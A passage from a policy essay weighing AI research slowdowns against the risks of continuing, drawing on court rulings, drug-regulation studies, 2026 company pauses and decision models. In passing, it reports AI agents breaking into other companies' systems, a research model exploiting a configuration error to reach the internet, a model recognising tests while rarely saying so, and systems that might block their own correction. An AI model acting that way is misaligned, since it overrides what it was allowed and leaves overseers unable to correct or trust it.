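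METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models, and Anthropic could remove non-public information from the text. In May METR had concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the report's own conclusion, so it is evidently willing to criticize the company. METR's published judgment deserves more weight than Anthropic's own, but less than it would if others could see the evidence. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organizations access similar to that of its internal risk teams, which would make the result depend less on any one evaluator's relationship with the company.

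A stake in the outcome is a reason to discount someone's word, but it matters much less for data that others can check. It would be a mistake to dismiss Naam's comparison because it relies partly on OpenAI's figures, or nostalgebraist's argument because its author is anonymous. Officials should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project all raised the alarm within a week of METR's assessment, and mostly because of it, so their agreement adds little to METR's findings.

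### The Pfizer judgment

European Union law has a rule for cases where experts disagree. In December 1998, the EU's Council of ministers banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, so that related medicines would stop working. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had reviewed Denmark's evidence and found no immediate risk to public health there. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban in court.

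The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. It held that an authority may act on a risk that science has not fully demonstrated, if the data available at the time adequately support it. An authority may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. It also cannot demand proof of zero risk, because no one can supply that.

The court also ruled that the Council didn't have to follow its committee, because scientists have expertise but voters can't hold them responsible for public policy. But an authority that departs from its committee's opinion must give reasons at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. The Council had done so by drawing on parts of the committee's analysis and on reports from other national and international bodies.

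Suppose a government's scientific committee advises that current AI models pose little risk of catastrophe, but ministers still want to limit automated research. Under the Pfizer rule, they could cite the measured speed-up at Anthropic, the incidents in which companies lost control of their agents, and any doubts in the committee's own report. They would also have to answer the objections, for instance by explaining why reasoning training doesn't account for the speed-up. It wouldn't be enough to say that nobody can rule out a disaster. Ministers who rejected a committee's advice to impose limits would need equally good reasons, and couldn't just point out that experts disagree.

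The ruling binds only EU institutions, and EU judges give those institutions wide discretion on scientific questions. The court also did not specify how much evidence separates a supported risk from a hypothetical one, so two careful courts could disagree about AI. Any government could still choose to follow the rule, but it would need access to the companies' evidence. Ministers who relied on METR's conclusion today couldn't give most of the reasons for it, because Anthropic has redacted them.

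## Comparing the costs of slowing with the risks of continuing

After hearing from experts, officials still have to weigh the harm a slowdown might cause against the harm it might prevent. Most claims about either are forecasts, so it is easy to accept the convenient ones and demand proof of the rest. One safeguard is to ask the same questions about every possible harm: how likely it is, how large it would be, whether it could be reversed, who would bear it, and what evidence supports the forecast.

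The answers depend on the policy. Suppose a government slows frontier AI research for a year or two while people keep using existing models.

### What a slowdown could cost

Amodei (2026), who advocates slowing down, also gives one of the most forceful accounts of what people could lose through delay. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

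About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI research would eventually prevent one death in ten, or 6 million a year. If a one-year slowdown delayed the cures by a full year, about 6 million more people would die. The delay could be shorter, because laboratory work and clinical trials take years however good the AI is, and biologists could keep using today's models during the slowdown. If the cures came only three months later, about 1.5 million more people would die. Both numbers are guesses, but the possibility of millions of deaths should count against slowing.

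IFP's proposal to shift resources to practical applications could reduce the harm from slowing AI research automation. More work on tools like AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might bring some benefits sooner. Lost economic growth is easier to make up than lost lives, although a year's delay matters a lot to people who are poor now.

A slowdown could also let a rival state or a less careful company take the lead. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argued that stopping alone would be a bad bet for a company that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds the most advanced systems itself, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. The arithmetic is sound, but every company can believe this about itself, in which case they all keep going.

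Rules can entrench the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. The best evidence comes from drug regulation. Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that stricter drug rules badly damaged research productivity at small American companies. The largest companies lost much less, and gained sales because they had less competition. An AI licence that cost every applicant the same would probably have a similar effect. A cap on the most capable models might do the opposite, because companies below the cap could catch up while the leaders waited.

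The last drawback of slowing is state overreach. Matthew Petti, writing in Reason in September 2026, argues that a ban on uncontrolled AI research would need tyrannical enforcement and would leave the public without the technology to defend itself against harmful uses of AI. This objection is serious for a research ban but much weaker for a reporting duty. Continuing carries some of the same risk. IFP thinks governments may respond with draconian measures if serious harm occurs before they have prepared, and it cites a recent proposal to ban AI data centers.

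### What continuing could cost

Defences may fall behind new capabilities. IFP reports that current models can design working viral genomes and do significantly better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as the ones that escaped from OpenAI, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The laboratory results and the break-ins have already happened, but the scale of future damage is a forecast, as are the cures.

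People may also lose the ability to oversee the research. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 AI agents, each writing about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words) per second, would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, or about one part in 10,000 of that output. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, that share would fall to about one part in a million four years later.

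People don't need to read everything, just as managers don't read all their employees' email, because other AI systems could pick out the suspicious parts. Lermen responds that people would then depend on an AI monitor they could trust, and that automation will probably speed up building one less than it speeds up capabilities. A program can automatically score code for speed, but there is no comparable score for honesty. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. According to Lermen, Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that Claude Mythos recognized the test in 29% of test transcripts, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

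Lermen also explains why such a failure might be permanent. A company that finds a fault in a model today can go back to an earlier version, retrain the model or pause. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals might stop the company from doing any of these. He accepts that shortages of chips, data or good ideas could keep progress from becoming explosive, which would leave more time to notice a problem.

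Continuing could concentrate power, just as slowing could. If a company's internal models improved much faster than the ones it sold, it could gain a large advantage in business, hacking or persuasion. IFP calls this speculative. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI's leaders present competition as a protection against concentrated power. Competition protects against this only while competitors stay close, and a feedback loop inside one company could put it too far ahead for the others to catch up.

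| | How likely? | How large? | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it? | What evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowing:** delayed medicines and growth | Likely if AI's benefits are near what its developers forecast | Possibly millions of deaths | Deaths no, lost growth mostly yes | Patients and poor people | Forecasts, plus some early uses in science |
| **Slowing:** a lost lead | Depends on the length of the slowdown and the rival's response | Possibly very large | Unclear | People in the countries that fall behind, or everyone if the new leader is careless | Measured gaps between models, and guesses about the response |
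| **Slowing:** entrenched companies | Likely under expensive licensing, less so under a cap | Moderate | Yes, by changing the rules | Smaller companies and customers | Studies of drug regulation |
| **Slowing:** state overreach | Unlikely with reporting duties, likelier with an enforced ban | Moderate to large | Usually, but slowly | Researchers and the public | Experience in other fields |
| **Continuing:** weak defences | Likely in some fields | Possibly millions of deaths | Deaths no, most other damage yes | The public | Capability tests and real break-ins |
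| **Continuing:** lost oversight | Experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more | Up to everyone alive | Perhaps not | Everyone, including people who never use AI | Incidents with weaker models, and arguments about stronger ones |
| **Continuing:** concentrated power | Unclear | Large | With difficulty | Everyone outside the leading company or state | Mostly historical analogy |

### Double standards

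Some opponents of regulation want proof of danger but accept forecasts of benefits without proof. John McGinnis, for example, calls AI's benefits certain. No study has shown that AI will cure most major diseases, or even that it could. Amodei predicts both the cures and the takeover of the internet in the same essay, with the same inside knowledge and financial interests. Since neither prediction has been proven, lack of proof is not a good reason to believe only the prediction of cures.

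People who reject precaution about AI systems sometimes apply it to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed AI safety regulation and wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance. Like people who warn about AI systems, he was predicting a disaster he couldn't prove.

Supporters of a slowdown often make the reverse mistake of asking developers to prove that research is safe while assuming that slowing it would work and do little harm. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but nobody has measured how much risk a year of alignment research removes. He opposed slowing down in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and thinks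 today's models are much better subjects. He may be right, but anyone who wants a slowdown still needs to give a detailed answer to his 2023 question about what people would do with the extra time.

A person can change their mind without applying a double standard. In January, Amodei criticized people who had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them (*The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, which is milder than a halt. Progress had sped up in the meantime, and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies.

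Swapping the two sides of an argument can test whether both face the same standard of proof. Someone who argues that there is no proof automated research will cause a catastrophe can substitute "there is no proof it will cure cancer" and see whether the conclusion still follows. Similarly, someone who objects that companies can't show their research is safe can ask whether anyone could show that a slowdown is safe.

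### When unequal treatment is fair

The usual reason for giving extinction more weight than the costs of slowing is that a government can speed research up again, but nobody can reverse extinction. Some costs of slowing are also irreversible, which weakens this argument for caution. Patients who die during the delay cannot be brought back, and a lost lead might be permanent if the new leader could stop others from catching up. The scale of extinction is a stronger reason for caution, because it would kill everyone, including those patients, and prevent all later generations. How much weight this reason deserves still depends on how likely extinction is and how much the slowdown would reduce that likelihood.

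The chance to learn also favours caution, provided someone uses the delay to learn. Researchers also learn by continuing, and they can learn some things only from stronger models. But a slowdown lets them act on a worrying result before the next model arrives. If a company just moved its researchers to another product, society would bear the drawbacks of the delay without learning anything from it.

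Consent is harder to weigh. Most of the people who could die in an AI catastrophe have never agreed to the risk and own no shares in the companies taking it. Patients whose treatments would be delayed by a slowdown haven't agreed to wait either. But many people see a moral difference between withholding a possible benefit, as a slowdown would, and taking away what people already have, as a catastrophe would. Someone dying of a disease that AI might have cured could reasonably disagree.

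### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. They were writing about technologies that might make people more intelligent, and they suggested asking anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present level is best. If no explanation is available, status quo bias is a likely reason for their view.

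The test also applies to the speed of AI research. Supporters of a slower pace can be asked whether an even slower one would be better still. Those who always answer yes want a permanent stop and should defend it, while those who answer no at some point have to say where the improvement ends, which they can reasonably do. The first year of extra safety research would probably deal with the most obvious problems and the fifth would achieve less, while patients kept dying and rivals kept catching up. At some point, another month of delay would do more harm than good.

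Anyone who opposes a slowdown because slower is worse also faces the question of whether companies should go faster by dropping safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That computing power could otherwise go to research. An opponent who would keep the monitoring already accepts some delay for safety, so the remaining disagreement is about how much delay to accept.

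A government that does nothing can't count on AI research staying at its current speed. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has already nearly doubled in speed. Further automation could raise the pace again, and a government that doesn't intervene is choosing to accept that. Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs and risks of making a change can justify keeping the status quo, and setting up a regulator does have costs. But the risk of change is a weaker reason not to act when conditions are changing quickly anyway.

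If a worldwide chip shortage had slowed frontier research by a third this year, many opponents of regulation would have put up with it, even though it would have delayed medicines as much as an equivalent policy. If they would resist the policy much more strongly, delayed medicines can't be the whole reason. A better explanation is that their main objections are about rival countries and government overreach, since a shortage slows every country at once and gives officials no new powers.

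### Deaths from delay in drug approval

Economists have tried for decades to measure how much harm caution does in medicine, where the victims of delay are as hard to identify as they would be for AI. An official who approves a harmful drug may have to explain the decision to a legislature, so officials have a personal reason to be too careful.

Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, studied the effects of a 1962 law in which Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier growth of the market to estimate how many drugs they would have introduced without the law, and attributed essentially the whole drop to it. He also found that few of the earlier drugs had been ineffective, so consumers had gained little from the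 stricter standard. He estimated that their net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug spending.

Later work supports the direction of this result more strongly than its size. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States but also about threefold in Britain. American regulation can't explain the British fall, so it probably accounts for only a twofold part of the American one.

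A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life and, on the most pessimistic assumptions about drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, lost about 56,000. The extra speed seems to have been well worth the risk. But Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. Hiring more reviewers is a safer way to save time than setting deadlines that make existing reviewers rush. For this reason, IFP's proposal to give the federal centre that evaluates AI models at least $84 million a year is sensible even for people who mainly worry about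 delay.

The drug studies are good evidence that delay can kill people whom nobody counts, but weaker evidence that AI regulators would be too cautious overall. The people saved by caution also go uncounted, because no one can identify the children whom the FDA saved from a second thalidomide. Peltzman had eight years of data after the law, which was enough to count missing drugs but not to measure how often the law prevented a rare disaster. Measuring prevention is even harder for AI, since the most feared event would happen only once. Another difference is that regulators can withdraw a bad drug, which harms only the people who took it.

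### The rival-state argument

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He suggested using export controls to build a larger lead and then using part of that lead to work on safety. With a two-year lead, for example, the United States might be able to spend six months on safety.

The lead today is much shorter than two years. In November, Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On December 3, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in hacking ability.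 The figures differ partly because they compare different things. American companies also have unreleased models, so their true lead is longer than a comparison of products would suggest.

If the leader stopped completely while its rival kept going, it would lose a month of its lead every month. A six-week stop would use up about half of a three-month lead, or an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would use up any of these leads. A partial slowdown would use up the lead more slowly. If the leader worked at three-quarters of its normal speed, a six-month lead would last two years. These figures are therefore a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but a fairly weak one against a short or partial slowdown.

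Anyone who uses the argument also has to assume several things about the rival:

- *It keeps up its own pace.* China might slow down too, by agreement or because its leaders fear losing control of AI. It might also see an opportunity and speed up. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline is a long way from an agreement on speed.
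- *Its progress doesn't depend on the leader's.* Some developers train their models on the outputs of better ones, and spies may steal the better models outright. If Chinese companies rely on this, slowing American companies would slow them as well. A delay that a company spends on protecting its models from theft could even preserve its lead.
- *The leader has no other way to stay ahead.* Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, but also that they have a substantial advantage in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.
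- *Whoever gets there first can control the result.* An American system that nobody could control would be about as dangerous as a Chinese one.

People are most likely to skip the last assumption, that developers can control what they build. The argument is a good one if they can, because it then matters a great deal who leads, but winning the race doesn't protect anyone if they can't. Someone who isn't sure has a reason to want both the lead and time for safety research. Amodei (2026) takes roughly this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a complete stop infeasible and undesirable but still wanting a slower pace.

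Transformer reports that technology companies have used the race with China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. The companies' interest in these outcomes is a reason to check their figures, but it doesn't justify dismissing the argument, because China's progress is real.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Until this year, nobody had much evidence on what slowing a frontier AI company would involve. Now OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed some of their own work more than once.

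After its agents broke into other companies' systems in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It gained stricter isolation of its research systems and much wider monitoring.

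Anthropic seemed to take a different view at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its own report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't assume a company is working at full speed just because it hasn't announced a pause.

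From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company investigated, closed the gap, and now trains its research models without live internet access. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI describes the pause as carrying a competitive cost but gives no amount. The pause led to a repair, but it is unclear whether the repair required stopping all training and evaluation, or whether the model would have done any damage if work had continued.

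During that pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only weeks for an improvement. Holding a model back from customers doesn't necessarily slow research, though, because the company can keep using it internally.

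Anthropic's latest delay is the closest to pacing in the July letter's sense, because no incident forced it. The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the time would go mainly to protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment, and that customers can still use its current models. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the delay doesn't cover the rest of the company's research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later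 stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The transfer of staff is better evidence than the new date that Anthropic is giving something up, since a company has little reason to take that many people off its main product for show.

So companies can slow down for a few weeks and survive, even in the middle of a race. But these episodes are a poor guide to a slowdown of a year or two. The companies chose the timing themselves, other work continued, and the two main competitors slowed down within months of each other, so neither fell far behind. A few weeks is also too short to see an effect on medicines or to find out how China would respond. And there is no way to count the accidents that the slowdowns may have prevented.

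Anthropic could fill one of these gaps in January by publishing what its 100 transferred employees found and fixed, and how much computing power it actually left unused. Outsiders would then have their first reasonable estimate of what six weeks of delay can achieve.

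## Calculating a decision when the probabilities are disputed

To decide whether a delay is worthwhile, officials need to know the chance of catastrophe if development continues, how much of that risk the delay would remove, and how much the delay would reduce the future's value. Experts dispute all of these numbers. A reasonable estimate of what six weeks of delay can achieve would help officials go beyond a rough calculation. The calculation won't end the disputes, but it shows which of them would change the decision.

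### A break-even formula

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if development continues, *r* the share of that risk a delay removes, and *c* the share of future value the delay costs. Score a future without a catastrophe as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. Continuing is then worth 1 − *p* on average. With a delay, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises to 1 − *p* + *pr*, but the future that follows is worth only 1 − *c*. Delay comes out ahead when (1 − *p* + *pr*)(1 − *c*) is greater than 1 − *p*, which rearranges to:

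*c* < *pr* / (1 − *p* + *pr*)

Suppose a delay removes 10% of the risk. An expert who puts *p* at 5% should accept the delay if it sacrifices no more than about 0.52% of future value. For an expert who puts *p* at 0.1%, the limit is about 0.01%. These limits differ about fiftyfold, although the experts agree about everything except *p*.

If a one-year delay loses one year of a good future, that is 0.52% of a future that lasts about 190 years, or 0.01% of one that lasts about 10,000. The more worried expert would therefore accept the delay if she cared equally about everyone in the next two centuries, while the less worried expert would have to care equally about everyone in the next 10,000 years to accept it. So *c* depends partly on how much weight a government gives to people who aren't born yet.

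The share *r* is as disputed as *p*. This table gives the highest cost worth paying, as a share of future value:

| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Delay removes 1% of the risk | Delay removes 10% | Delay removes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.52% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.25% | 2.4% | 7.0% |

Two people who both put *p* at 5% can still differ thirtyfold on how much a delay is worth, if one thinks it would remove very little of the risk and the other thinks it would remove nearly a third. If companies waste the time, *r* is close to zero. If the delay lets a careless rival take the lead, *r* is negative, and the delay isn't worth any sacrifice.

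Much of this stops mattering when a policy sacrifices little enough. A reporting duty that reduced future value by a thousandth of a percent would be justified even at a *p* of 0.1%, provided it removed 2% of the risk.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have built more detailed versions of this calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long people should keep using a hypothetical AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone in any year they used it.

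Jones starts from the value a typical American puts on a year of life, which is about $250,000, or roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is equivalent to 6% of consumption. AI adds 10% to consumption over that year, so people should go ahead. At a 2% risk, the loss rises to 12% and exceeds the gain, so they should stop at once. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", but most people who worry about AI couldn't say with any confidence which is closer to the truth.

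At a 1% yearly risk of extinction, how long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar, so at some point they should stop running it. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If extra wealth loses its value faster, at a rate many economists consider more realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, becoming 57% richer and accepting a 4% chance of extinction.

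In a second model, the risk comes all at once, when people first switch the AI on. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting:

| How fast extra wealth loses its value | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (risk aversion of about 1) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
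| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, infinite wealth hardly changes the lower two rows because well-being has a ceiling there. With a risk aversion of 2, an average American's life today scores 6 and an infinitely rich person's scores 7, and nobody should take a large risk of losing 6 to gain 1. The ceiling doesn't limit the benefit of longer lives. If AI halves death rates, people are trading one risk of death against another, and they can accept a much larger chance of catastrophe.

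An official who would reject a 5% risk and one who would accept 25% may therefore agree about AI safety but disagree about medicine. Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what happens to death rates. In Jones's infinite-wealth case, with a risk aversion of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they halve, because all the later generations would live longer too.

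None of these numbers is an argument against delay. The second model compares using AI now with never using it. Jones points out that waiting might be better while safety research lowers the risk, and that his calculations would apply once the risk couldn't fall any further. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

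### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000.

Money can't remove all of the risk, so Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, makes assumptions about how much spending reduces it. His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which is removable. It also assumes that spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of the removable part, and it gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from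 1% to 0.67%.

The best level of spending in the main case is several times what most countries spend on defence, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best level falls to 5.9% of output. If the initial risk is 0.1%, it is zero. In the main case, the first dollar of spending buys about three dollars' worth of safety, but with a tenth of the risk it buys only about 30 cents' worth. Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. The best level averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs. In most of those, the risk was small and hard to reduce (low *p* and low *r*).

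The two papers needn't conflict, although risks of 25% or more are acceptable in some cases in one, and the other supports spending a fortune to reduce a risk of 1%. Accepting a risk when the only alternative is to give up the benefit doesn't make it wasteful to reduce that risk. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 25% chance of death would still pay a great deal for a better surgeon.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes in general, even without counting the vast number of people who might live in the future. This supports funding safety research more strongly than slowing AI, because funding research doesn't let competitors get ahead.

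### Slower adoption while society learns

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which people have to learn the risk, which Jones's planners know from the start. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have switched won't be able to switch back.

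Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times the output of each industry that uses the new technology. Half of those industries cannot stop using the technology once they have adopted it. Under Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and to about 8% after twenty. The best policy is to begin with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows.

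If output grows by 2.6% a year with the new technology, compared with 2% with the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and when output grows nearly as fast as people discount the future, they lose little by starting late. This holds only when the damage is large. If a disaster would cost an industry less than the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

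The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that society learns at the same rate however many industries use the technology, so waiting means losing some output but no knowledge. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people things they couldn't learn otherwise, in which case a few industries should experiment. They also accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

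The model fits AI research automation only loosely, because it describes how widely people use a technology rather than how fast developers improve it. It also treats quiet years as equally reassuring however much the technology has changed. Ten quiet years with today's AI systems would be weak evidence about a system that had been through several rounds of automated research, so the model may be too optimistic about how much people can learn by waiting. It also can't handle the growth rates that many AI developers expect. The mathematics only works if growth stays below the 4% rate at which people discount the future, while Jones assumes growth of 10%.

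### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known recent case against a long delay. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now increases their life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

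The 97% figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that superintelligence would give people 1,400 years. If it gave them 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. The figure also comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, a weakness it shares with Jones's limits.

Bostrom's calculations about timing are more useful. Each year of waiting exposes people to about a 2.5% chance of dying of something else first, but safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After one year the risk is 18%, so the chance of surviving the launch has risen from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. That is about equal to the chance of dying during the year, and Bostrom finds that the best delay is only eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, the first year raises the chance of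 survival from 50% to 55%, a 10% improvement, and the best delay is more than nine years. If it is 5%, the improvement is about 0.5%, and the best choice is to launch immediately.

The best delay depends on how much people discount the future. At a 3% annual discount rate, distant centuries of life count for less, and the best delay for a 20% risk rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

Bostrom also argues that a pause does the most good once a finished system exists but before people use it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He assumes that safety research would remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system is finished and 25% for the following year, compared with 5% or 10% a year beforehand. In his scenarios, the best pause for a system with a 20% initial risk is usually a few months and never much more than a year. He would often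 speed up development to finish the system sooner.

Bostrom's argument is reasonable if someone can stop at the right moment. But a company whose models were improving themselves might pass that moment within weeks, and its rivals might not stop. A government that likes his plan therefore still needs what the July 2026 letter asked for, the capacity to slow AI research. His conclusion also depends heavily on his assumption about the burst of safety progress, which is a guess.

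The decision depends even more on whose interests count. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who gives full weight to future generations, if the delays make extinction less likely. In a LessWrong comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered. The paper is good evidence that delay has a real downside for people alive now, especially the old and the sick, but Bostrom doesn't offer it as a complete answer.

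### When learning favours waiting

Option value is a more general way to account for what people could learn during a delay. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers land, such as a valley, that someone could either develop or preserve. Development is irreversible, but a preserved valley can still become a reservoir later. If people will learn more about what the valley is worth, they have an extra reason to wait, even if they don't mind taking risks.

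Suppose there is a 20% chance that automated AI research is dangerous. Continuing scores −200 if it is dangerous and 100 if it isn't, for an average of 40. Stopping permanently scores 0. A government that could only choose between these two options would continue.

Suppose the decision-maker can wait a year, which lowers the payoff by 10 points if the research turns out to be safe. Going ahead after the year without having learned anything gives an average of 32 points, which is worse than not waiting. If the decision-maker learns during the year whether the research is safe, and goes ahead only if it is, the average is 72. Learning the truth therefore adds 40 points.

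Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Researchers can likewise gather some evidence about AI without training more powerful models, by studying existing ones, measuring how much AI speeds up their own work, and investigating past break-ins. Other evidence may come only from building the next model.

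If all the evidence came from going ahead, a limited trial could beat both waiting and continuing at full speed. Suppose a trial reveals whether the research is dangerous, does 20 points of harm if it is, and reduces the benefit by 10 points if it is not. The trial averages 68 points, compared with 40 for continuing and 32 for waiting. Such a trial might let AI agents run experiments on small models for several months before they work on a frontier model. But it is only worth running if the people in charge can contain it and stop it. A trial that could do the full 200 points of harm would average 32, the same as waiting and learning nothing.

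Slowing down can also be hard to undo. The OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis notes that a policy's costs, like the harm it prevents, may be irreversible. Examples include a lost lead and a new agency with inspectors and a budget, since such agencies rarely close when their original purpose has gone. Option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, and for AI a short delay is more likely to be that choice than a long one.

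### Catastrophes without an upper limit

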